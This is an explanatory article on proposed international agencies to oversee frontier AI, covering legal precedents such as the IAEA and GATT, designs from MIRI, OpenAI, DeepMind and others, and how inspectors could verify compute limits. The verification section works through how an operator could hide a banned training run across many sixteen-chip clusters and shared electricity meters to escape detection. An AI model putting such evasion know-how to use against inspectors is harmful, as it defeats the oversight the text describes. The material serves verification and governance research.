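# International oversight agencies for AI: inspection and enforcement powers, and whether institutions can come before a treaty

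## What is an international oversight agency, and what counts as coming before a treaty?

An international oversight agency is an organisation that several states set up to watch over an activity none of them can manage alone. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Researchers, AI company executives and some governments have called for a similar body for artificial intelligence. Under the stronger proposals, it would monitor the development of the most capable systems, inspect their developers and act against violations. Because a treaty limiting AI could take years to negotiate, if states ever agree on one, some advocates want to build the agency first. They cite nuclear, aviation and financial regulators as precedents. Whether these precedents support their case depends on what such bodies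 can legally do and on what counts as coming before a treaty.

### How states build an international organisation

The usual definition comes from the 2011 *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law. It says an international organisation is established by "a treaty or other instrument governed by international law" and has its own legal personality, so the organisation itself can hold rights and owe obligations, as well as its members. The Commission's drafting committee has since proposed a further requirement that at least one organ be able to express a will distinct from that of the members, as its chair explained in Paparinskis (2023), *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*. Some committee members thought this superfluous, and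 the text was still at its first reading in May 2026, according to Fife (2026), *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*. The requirement matters for oversight because an accused member could block an accusation if the agency needed every member's agreement to make it.

The IAEA has the standard parts. The IAEA Statute of 1956 is its founding agreement, the legal text that creates an organisation and sets its organs and powers. All members sit in a General Conference, which meets every year, and each has one vote. A smaller Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions. The Statute reserves ten Board seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology and adds the most advanced member from any region those ten leave out, so the countries with the most to inspect always have a say in how inspection works. The Conference elects 22 more Board members.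 The Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, to head the secretariat. Secretariat staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. Members fund the agency on a scale modelled on the UN's, and a member that falls two years behind loses its vote.

Many international bodies have much less than this. The literature review *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations like the IAEA from treaty secretariats, which mainly help states carry out one treaty, and from informal coalitions of states such as the G7 and G20.

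### State consent

None of these bodies has inherent power over a country. The International Law Commission noted in its 2011 commentary on the responsibility of international organisations that states have general authority, while an organisation has only the functions its founders created it to perform.

Entering a country is harder still. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, held in the case of the SS *Lotus* that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless custom or a treaty permits it. The ruling was about states, but it also limits agencies, because states cannot give an agency a right that they do not have themselves. An inspector therefore has no official authority at a reactor or a data centre without the host government's permission.

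The United Nations Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council act against threats to peace. Even these measures rest on consent, since members accepted the Charter when they joined. They are also of little use against the Council's five permanent members, who can veto them. Those five include the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier AI (models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time).

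States usually consent to a treaty in two steps. A government signs the text, and later declares itself bound through what the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls ratification, acceptance, approval or accession. Domestic procedures, often including a vote in parliament, come between the two steps, and many signed treaties stall there. A treaty among many states then typically needs a set number of ratifications before it enters into force, or becomes binding. The IAEA Statute needed eighteen, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

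A state can join an agency without accepting its inspections. Under the Statute, the IAEA applies safeguards, its system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections, to projects that it assists and to other activities where the states concerned request them. Inspection therefore requires consent beyond membership, which a state can give facility by facility or by accepting a general duty in a substantive treaty. A substantive treaty binds states to do or refrain from something, such as not acquiring nuclear weapons or not training AI above a certain limit. An agency's founding agreement can exist for years without such a treaty, and much of the argument over AI is about how useful an agency is without one.

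### A ladder of powers

"Oversight" covers activities that ask very different things of states. Ranked roughly by how much a state gives up, they form a ladder:

1. Convene. The G20 brings large economies to one table and cannot bind them to anything.
2. Assess evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, reviews the science for governments and leaves the choice of policy to them.
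3. Set standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO, adopts technical standards for aviation that nearly every state has taken up.
4. Collect reports. A state that departs from an ICAO standard must notify ICAO of the difference.
5. Review states. The Financial Action Task Force, or FATF, which works against money laundering, has experts from other countries examine each member and publishes the ratings.
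6. Inspect sites. Where IAEA safeguards apply, the Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material.
7. Declare a violation. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a violation, it must inform all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
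8. Impose consequences. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT, the member countries could jointly authorise an injured country to withdraw trade concessions from the offender.

Bodies do not have to acquire these powers in order. GATT's members could authorise retaliation without employing inspectors, because tariffs are public and exporters notice when they rise. Nuclear enrichment and AI training are easier to hide, so an agency that intends to declare violations in those fields needs inspectors or another way to detect them.

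An oversight agency's powers increase most when it moves from reviewing states to inspecting sites. Before that point, a government can largely choose which documents to hand over and whom to invite. Inspectors with a right of access can visit sites and see what the government left out.

The IAEA's strongest penalties are also weaker than they sound. When a state fails to correct a violation, the IAEA's Board can cut off the agency's assistance and call for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties hurt a state that wants something from the agency. The IAEA depends on the Security Council or on governments acting on their own for anything harsher.

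### Four meanings of "before a treaty"

The claim that an institution can come before a treaty runs together four situations:

- A body with its own founding agreement exists before the substantive treaty it later serves. The IAEA was at work about a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges most countries to accept its inspections.
- A body has no treaty at all. FATF is one example. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on rules for banks, is another.
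- A body works provisionally while its treaty awaits entry into force, as the organisation for the nuclear test ban has done since the 1990s.
- A technical group works before negotiations begin. Seismologists from many countries studied how to detect underground nuclear tests long before diplomats sat down to draft the test ban.

The IAEA is the usual example in arguments for building institutions first, but it fits only the first item on this list. States founded the IAEA by treaty. Its Statute easily meets the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty, which covers any written agreement between states under international law "whatever its particular designation". Governments had to negotiate, sign and ratify the Statute. The agency's history can therefore show that states may accept a modest treaty setting up an agency years before they accept a demanding one about their own conduct, but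 it cannot show that an inspectorate needs no treaty.

The IAEA also had a short provisional phase. An annex to its Statute created a preparatory commission, a temporary body that sets up an organisation before its treaty enters into force. The annex took effect on 26 October 1956, the day the Statute opened for signature and before any state had ratified it. The commission's eighteen member governments could hire staff, borrow money from the UN, draft a first budget and recommend a site for the headquarters, but they had no power to inspect anything.

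Bodies without any treaty avoid the wait for ratification but have weaker legal standing. The 2011 definition includes organisations established by some "other instrument governed by international law". It is unclear whether that covers a body that states create through a non-binding text, and Paparinskis reported that the drafting committee left the question for its commentary. The uncertainty has practical effects, since the IAEA Statute provides for the immunities the agency and its staff need in every member's territory, whereas an informal body has to rely on whatever each country's law offers.

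Early technical work needs the fewest resources of the four options and is the easiest to overlook, because it often happens within another organisation. It can also take a long time. Roberts, a critic of proposals for an "IPCC for AI" cited in *International AI Institutions*, observes that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Roberts takes this as a sign that AI governance is too immature for such a panel. It could equally be a reason to start the assessments now, since the earlier ones made the climate panel possible.

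### Provisional application, and the case of GATT

A preparatory commission gets an organisation ready but does not by itself put the treaty's rules into effect. States can do that separately, through provisional application. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows them to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree in some other way.

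The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) says that provisional application creates a binding obligation unless the parties agree otherwise, and that a state that breaches it is responsible as it would be for other breaches of international law. The guide also notes that states can provisionally apply the clauses that set up a treaty's monitoring bodies, so that these bodies start work early. In principle, an AI inspectorate could therefore begin inspecting while parliaments were still debating ratification.

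The main weakness of provisional application is that a state can normally end it just by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission decided against adding a default notice period. By contrast, the IAEA Statute barred members from withdrawing in its first five years unless they were unwilling to accept an amendment.

States have applied treaties provisionally even where the treaty does not mention the practice. Syria declared that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no clause on the subject, and neither the other parties nor the convention's organisation objected. The International Law Commission treats this case as exceptional, and in its guide it calls for the other states to accept such a declaration expressly rather than by silence.

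The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the longest-running example of provisional application on a large scale. After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization to stand beside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Its charter would take time, so 23 of them agreed on a smaller deal to cut tariffs in the meantime. In a protocol to *The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, eight governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, undertook to apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948. Negotiators finished the larger charter in Havana that March. It never entered into force because opposition at home led the Truman administration to give up on winning congressional support by the end of 1950, as Toye recounts in *The International Trade Organization*. The World Trade Organization's *The GATT years* describes GATT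 as a provisional agreement and organisation for 47 years, until the WTO absorbed it.

By then GATT had 128 members. It had cut tariffs over repeated rounds of negotiation and given countries a way to bring complaints against each other. But McRae (2021) explains in *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that its provisional status affected how it worked. GATT had no real institutional structure. An "interim" secretariat, meant for the organisation that was never established, handled the administration, and the members investigated complaints collectively because the text laid down no procedure. The lack of structure was partly deliberate, since the drafters wanted to avoid suggesting that they were creating a provisional trade organisation. Some rules went largely unenforced. McRae writes that GATT never exercised real control over customs unions and free trade areas because the conditions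 for them proved so hard to apply.

GATT is good evidence that provisional rules can last and shape what states do. It is a much weaker model for an inspectorate, because it never had to uncover anything a government was hiding. It also began with a finished text, whereas states have no agreed text for a limit on AI training. Provisional application shortens the wait between agreeing on a treaty and being bound by it, but it does not shorten the negotiation.

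### Why frontier AI raises the question

A few companies in a few states build the most capable AI models, and people everywhere live with the results. Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), gives the example of a language model trained in Silicon Valley and in use in Nairobi seconds later. The United States and China can each regulate the developers on their own soil, so Huang's conclusion that no single state can regulate the technology effectively is a little too strong. But neither can restrain the other's developers alone, and a government that slows its own companies may hand the lead to a rival. Two governments could both prefer a joint limit to a race and still race, because each fears being the only one to hold back. An agency able to check compliance would ease that fear, which is the main reason for wanting one. The reason for wanting it early is that the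 IAEA Statute took many years to conclude, as Huang points out, and AI capabilities now change within months. The United States has also been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements, which *International AI Institutions* lists among the reasons for caution about new institutions. The small number of leading developers means that inspectors would have few sites to visit, but also that an agency would achieve little without the consent of the governments that have the most to lose by giving it.

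## What agencies have been proposed for AI?

Calls for an international AI agency became common in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They expected that efforts to build such AI would eventually need a counterpart to the IAEA, with authority over any project above a set level of capability or compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict what companies could deploy. They suggested that companies could start by voluntarily following some of the rules such an agency might impose.

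Other authors have compared quite different bodies to the IAEA. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts the proposals into seven models by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating national policy and regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research, and distributing the benefits of AI. Only enforcement clearly requires inspectors with a right of entry. Most proposals combine two or three of the seven models.

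The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, considered an international agency but did not recommend one in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN secretariat. The report added that states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Two people involved in the advisory body have since concluded that the world should start building an agency now, though a much milder one than the report described.

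### The International Superintelligence Agency

The most detailed design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban the development of superintelligence and create an International Superintelligence Agency, or ISIA. It is published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law, and expect real negotiators to spread the contents over several treaties.

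In a note to *Article III*, which sets up the agency, the drafters observe that the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign tasks to the IAEA because it already existed. AI has no such body, so the drafters' treaty has to create one. Others cite the IAEA as a precedent for building an institution before a treaty, but the drafters treat its earlier founding as an advantage that the nuclear negotiators had.

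Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, states would have to list their large clusters of AI chips and move them to declared sites while the agency monitored the process. The agency would therefore need trained staff soon after the treaty takes effect, but none of the draft's fifteen articles provides for a preparatory commission to hire and train them. The draft also doesn't set the number of ratifications the treaty needs.

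The ISIA has the same three-part structure as the IAEA. All parties meet in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each. An Executive Council of fifteen members makes most of the decisions. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, taking geography into account. The Council appoints a Director-General by a two-thirds vote to run the Technical Secretariat.

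The five permanent members have no veto. If the agency receives credible information about a suspicious site, eight of the fifteen Council members can order a challenge inspection, and the host state then has 24 hours to open the site. The United States or China could therefore be outvoted about a data centre on its own territory, whereas either could veto such a decision in the Security Council. Under the draft, however, no state has to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year unless the Council raises the number, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the individual inspectors. A state could stall by withholding approval, which is presumably why the agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors whom states have approved in advance.

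The inspectors would enforce a near-halt to large-scale AI training. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure a run's size. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand and hand over the training code, and the agency can refuse the run or pause it midway. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

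Under these limits, people could go on using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Training it took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the maximum, according to a later MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

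The draft would also require any group of chips with more capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. The agency would track new chips from the factory onwards, and could interview researchers to check that nobody was doing banned work on better training methods. It would not have to prove intent, because a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to have been aiming for superintelligence.

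Fixed limits on computation would allow more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²³, well within the permitted range. The Director-General can therefore lower the training limits, shrink the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or widen the research ban immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council tries for consensus for 24 hours, then votes by simple majority of those present, so six votes would be enough at the minimum attendance of ten.

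States would be delegating a great deal of power. A handful of Council members could tighten the numerical limits that bind every party, even though a single objection can block a formal amendment to the treaty. A state that cannot meet an aviation standard can notify ICAO of the difference and carry on, but the only option for a party to this treaty would be to leave, on twelve months' notice and after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters.

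Enforcement rests largely with governments. The Council can demand more monitoring, order a violator to surrender hardware, call for sanctions and recommend "protective actions", up to military strikes on AI facilities. But a state with credible evidence can take such action itself, even against a country that never joined the treaty, and the Council reviews it afterwards. Parties can agree not to treat strikes on one another as aggression, but their agreement does not bind a country outside the treaty.

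### The coalition version

In a November 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team kept most of these limits but replaced the agency with a coalition. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others later. The two must agree on every proactive decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the work of the earlier agency's secretariat, and either government can veto its decisions, including the Director-General's emergency changes. There is no conference of all parties, and the Council's members fund the budget.

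American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would also both have to approve any permitted training run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it could start. The technical body would pass information about declared runs to Washington and Beijing so that each could check the other with its own people and intelligence, whereas the ISIA was to keep such information to itself unless it found a violation.

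No agreement works without the United States and China, the two countries that lead frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also argue that an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to consent, and they expect most other countries would follow the United States and China.

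This secures the great powers' participation but makes the agency less independent. Article III of the new draft has the Council decide on challenge inspections by consensus, which appears to let either government refuse one on its own soil. Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but a two-member body in which each member has a veto has more in common with the American–Soviet missile treaties they also cite, under which each side verified the other's compliance.

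Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard for it to join a treaty alongside China. The paper points out that Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. It suggests a similar arrangement for AI, which could allow inspections even if Taiwan didn't join the treaty.

The two MIRI texts differ on timing. The notes on the book's website advise against smaller first steps, because the drafters think the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement, as arms control has often done.

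### An agency without inspectors

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, were both involved in the UN advisory body. In July 2026, as the UN's new dialogue on AI met in Geneva, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency.

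The proposed agency would maintain a shared base of evidence about AI, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulatory staff, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. The proposal explicitly rules out licensing every model, and it includes no inspectors or penalties. In Maas and Villalobos's terms, the agency would combine scientific consensus, policy coordination and the sharing of benefits. Enforcement would be left to national regulators, many of whom the agency would first have to train.

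Chesterman and Hall write that the modest agency they propose "need not begin as a universal treaty body", since waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. They want a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies to begin and to earn legitimacy as it grows. The agency would take over work already under way in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes. The phrase "universal treaty body" leaves open whether the founders would sign a smaller treaty among themselves or none at all, and that choice would decide whether the agency had legal personality and immunities from the start.

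Chesterman and Hall propose middle powers as founders, such as Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe and India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states in Asia. They call the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but would not let either delay the start. This is plausible for the functions they list. For example, Singapore and Germany can compare testing methods without permission from the United States. Exchanging information about frontier risks is harder, because much of that information belongs to companies that answer to other governments.

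### OpenAI's forum

OpenAI has returned to the 2023 idea several times in 2026, in changing forms. In February, Altman told the AI Impact Summit in India that the world may need something like the IAEA, able to respond rapidly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 13 May, hours before President Trump met President Xi, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI would support a US-led global body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

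Five weeks later, at the G7 summit in France, Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries" to work out standards together, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). An OpenAI official said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created without a treaty after the financial crisis and which Carney once chaired.

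Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum on AI in the *Financial Times* at the start of July, according to SiliconANGLE's summary, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent experts would sit on the forum. It would establish accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and dangers, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Altman thought it could also govern the labs and restrain the commercial pressure to race. He cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as examples to follow.

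Those three models have very different powers, and Altman did not choose between them. His description omits the inspections and audits of the 2023 proposal. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, since outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. The only leverage on offer is access to the technology. Days before the G7 meeting, the Trump administration had shown that access could be withdrawn when it cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most capable models on security grounds. Access gives countries without frontier models a good reason to join and follow the rules, but it does much less to restrain the American labs, which already have the technology.

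The forum's legal basis is also unsettled. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), a post from mid-July, Lehane argued that a bipartisan federal law would give the international effort a strong foundation. American states would align their rules first, Congress would turn them into a national standard, and the United States would then lead other countries towards a common one. This sequence puts domestic law before the international body and includes no treaty. Lehane also did not say in the post whether China could still be a member, and his repeated references to "democratic AI" suggest that the company has moved away from what he said in May.

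### Hassabis's standards body and the leaders' call

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similarly ambitious plan in the same month. It centres on an American standards body that would regulate the industry from within. Fortune (2026) called it a "FINRA for AI", after the body through which American brokers police themselves under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, the United States could make them compulsory for any model sold there. If testers found a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

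This agency would need no treaty because it would not really be an international organisation. It could influence foreign developers who want American customers, but not those who don't.

In September, Finland's president and other signatories published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN member states to explore a new international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. By 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

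Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors, but it could equally mean certifying private evaluators or supplying methods for governments to use on their own companies. The body would call a meeting when AI reached a capability threshold, but the leaders did not say who would decide that a threshold had been crossed. That could become the most contested power if a meeting were expected to lead to restrictions. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree on an inclusive framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

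China has meanwhile promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization of its own. The proposals above compare as follows:

| Design | Founding text | Members | Who decides | What it may inspect | After a violation | Must a treaty come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Superintelligence Agency | A treaty that also bans superintelligence | All parties | Council of 15, mostly by majority | Chips, chip factories, training runs, research | Sanctions; force by individual states | Yes, the same treaty |
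| MIRI's coalition | An agreement led by the US and China | US and China, then others | The two powers, by consensus | Much the same | Sanctions; disruption by members | Yes for the full halt, with earlier voluntary steps |
| Chesterman and Hall's agency | Open | Willing states, with scientists, civil society and companies | Open | Nothing | Open | No universal treaty |
| OpenAI's forum | Open; US law as a foundation | US-led; China's place unclear | Open | Open | Loss of access, by implication | Apparently not |
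| Hassabis's standards body | US arrangement, voluntary at first | Frontier developers | Open | Models before release | Coordinated slowdown; later, no US sales | No |
| The leaders' call | For UN members to explore | UN members | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The most detailed designs have the least political support. MIRI's drafts specify who votes and what majority is required, but no government has adopted them. The leaders of more than twenty countries back an institution whose voting rules, inspection rights and legal form have not yet been drafted.

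### Where the designs disagree

The proposals differ most in purpose. MIRI wants to stop frontier development, possibly for decades, while the others want it to continue under common standards. This difference largely determines whether a treaty has to come first. A standards body can do useful work with half the world's countries, because every tested model is a gain. But a halt fails if one capable developer stays outside it, so an agency to enforce it can do little until the main powers have agreed to be bound by it. The two sides also disagree about when the danger begins. Hassabis wants testers to examine a finished model a month before release. Scher and colleagues think that is too late, because a sufficiently dangerous model should never be trained, and nobody can reliably predict from the plans for a training run what the model will be able to do.

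The proposals differ on which states should start. MIRI's later paper proposes the United States and China together, OpenAI proposes the United States and its allies, and Chesterman and Hall propose the middle powers. Most of those who signed the leaders' call are also middle or small powers. Such a group can build expertise, agree on tests and have a text ready for when the larger states become interested, but it cannot inspect data centres in the United States or China. Some of its members do have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with a hold on the supply chain might earn a seat on the Council. A start by the middle powers looks sound for standards but weak for inspection, and a start by the United States and China would be the reverse, if they could agree on one.

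The role of companies differs from one proposal to the next. MIRI's drafts treat them only as something states must control and give them no seat on any body. Hassabis would have the industry largely regulate itself under government oversight. Chesterman and Hall answer that companies should be part of the conversation "but not owners of it". They see the main conflict as between public authority and private power, more than between East and West, and note that Altman's article never mentioned the UN. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, recommends accepting the companies' proposal, adding government and civil society to the standard-setting, and making the results enforceable. Even Lehane wrote that decisions about frontier safety should not rest with the labs alone.

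Involving companies early has a practical benefit, because until a law or treaty compels access, an agency can test only the models that developers choose to hand over. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November, is an attempt to work within that limit. It was signed by six governments (France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society organisations. Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, and neither was the United States, the national authority for most of the American companies that signed. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise and oversee. They did not create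 an international inspectorate.

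## What would inspectors of AI monitor, and how?

Most proposals for an AI inspectorate focus on chips, because the other ingredients of AI are much harder to count. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a drive, but frontier training takes thousands of specialised processors that use a lot of electricity. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, describes compute as detectable, quantifiable and excludable, meaning that suppliers can withhold it.

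An inspector who knows where every chip is still has to find out what each one was doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on the research literature and 18 expert interviews to break the job into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- Operators described their declared work accurately.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
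- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centre, or large scattered collection of chips, is missing from the declarations.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of chips running for months. The system is about as reliable as its weakest check, because a cheat needs only one to fail.

An inspection system would go through roughly these steps:

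| Step | What goes in | What inspectors learn | What the inspected party reveals | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Lists of chips, sites, owners and uses | What should be where | Locations, quantities, purposes | Yes, if the law requires it |
| Search for undeclared sites | Sales records, satellite images, electricity data | Whether large sites are missing from the lists | Nothing to satellites; otherwise sales and meter records | Yes for large sites, partly for small ones |
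| Monitoring of declared chips | Power readings, network traffic, chip logs | Whether the chips did the declared work | Activity patterns, plus code and data under protection | Prototypes only |
| On-site inspection | Inventories, serial numbers, equipment | Whether the chips are present and working | The building and its hardware | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Testimony | Hidden projects, false declarations | Access to employees | Yes, with unknown reliability |
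| Model evaluation | A model and a set of tests | What the model can do | Controlled access to the model | Partly |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which agreements states could verify under pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can split training between many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military and intelligence uses. They concluded that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data-centre computing. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

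### Declarations and the search for missing chips

States would first require companies to declare their AI chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with production and sales records. Production is the easy part to check, because an agency could count chips as they leave a handful of factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need.

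Chips are harder to trace after that, because Nvidia's pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip. They suggest tracing random samples, but rate even that as not very effective because sellers can forge documents. They expect better results from timing how long a chip takes to answer servers at known locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. This method requires no visit, but it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

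Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch has traced only 15% of them to a specific facility, though it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

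Satellite images can help inspectors find large data centres. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs a cooling plant that looks unusual for a building of its size. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it.

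### A worked example

Researchers still use Nvidia's H100 as a unit of computing power, although it is no longer the company's newest chip. It can perform 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs achieve around 40% of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt (kW), and adds 60% for cooling. The site would draw about 48 megawatts (MW), as much as 40,000 American homes.

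A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaties would allow, takes only about 29,000 chip-days. An operator could finish it in the same 96 days with 300 chips drawing half a megawatt. Analysts with satellite images would probably find the first site but have little chance of finding the 300-chip site.

An operator could also make the larger run harder to detect by using fewer chips for longer. Parshall estimates that the 10²⁶ run would need only about 2,000 chips if it took two years and used faster 8-bit arithmetic. The chips could be split into groups of sixteen, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered. Each group and its cooling would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 households.

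Electricity companies can find loads of that size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that their sites drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by over 80%. A group of AI chips on its own meter would stand out even more because, unlike most businesses, it runs day and night.

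Chips are harder to find when they share an electricity meter with a much larger user, and inspectors would have to visit in person. Parshall counts about 235,000 sites in the United States that use enough power to hide sixteen chips. The table shows how many random visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a hidden training run within two years. Parshall's figures stop at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the last row extends the same formula.

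| Size of hidden run (FLOP) | Sixteen-chip sites needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,235 | 284 |
| 10²⁶ | 124 | 2,796 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | about 91,000 |

Larger training runs take fewer inspections to catch, because they need more sites and finding any one site exposes the whole run. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP looks enforceable through inspections, but a limit of 10²⁴ would take three times as many as the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency carries out each year.

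These figures assume that inspectors never overlook chips and that the electricity data has not been falsified. The second assumption is reasonable when a government polices its own companies. It fails if the government itself is cheating and controls the grid, which is the case an international agency would worry about most. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

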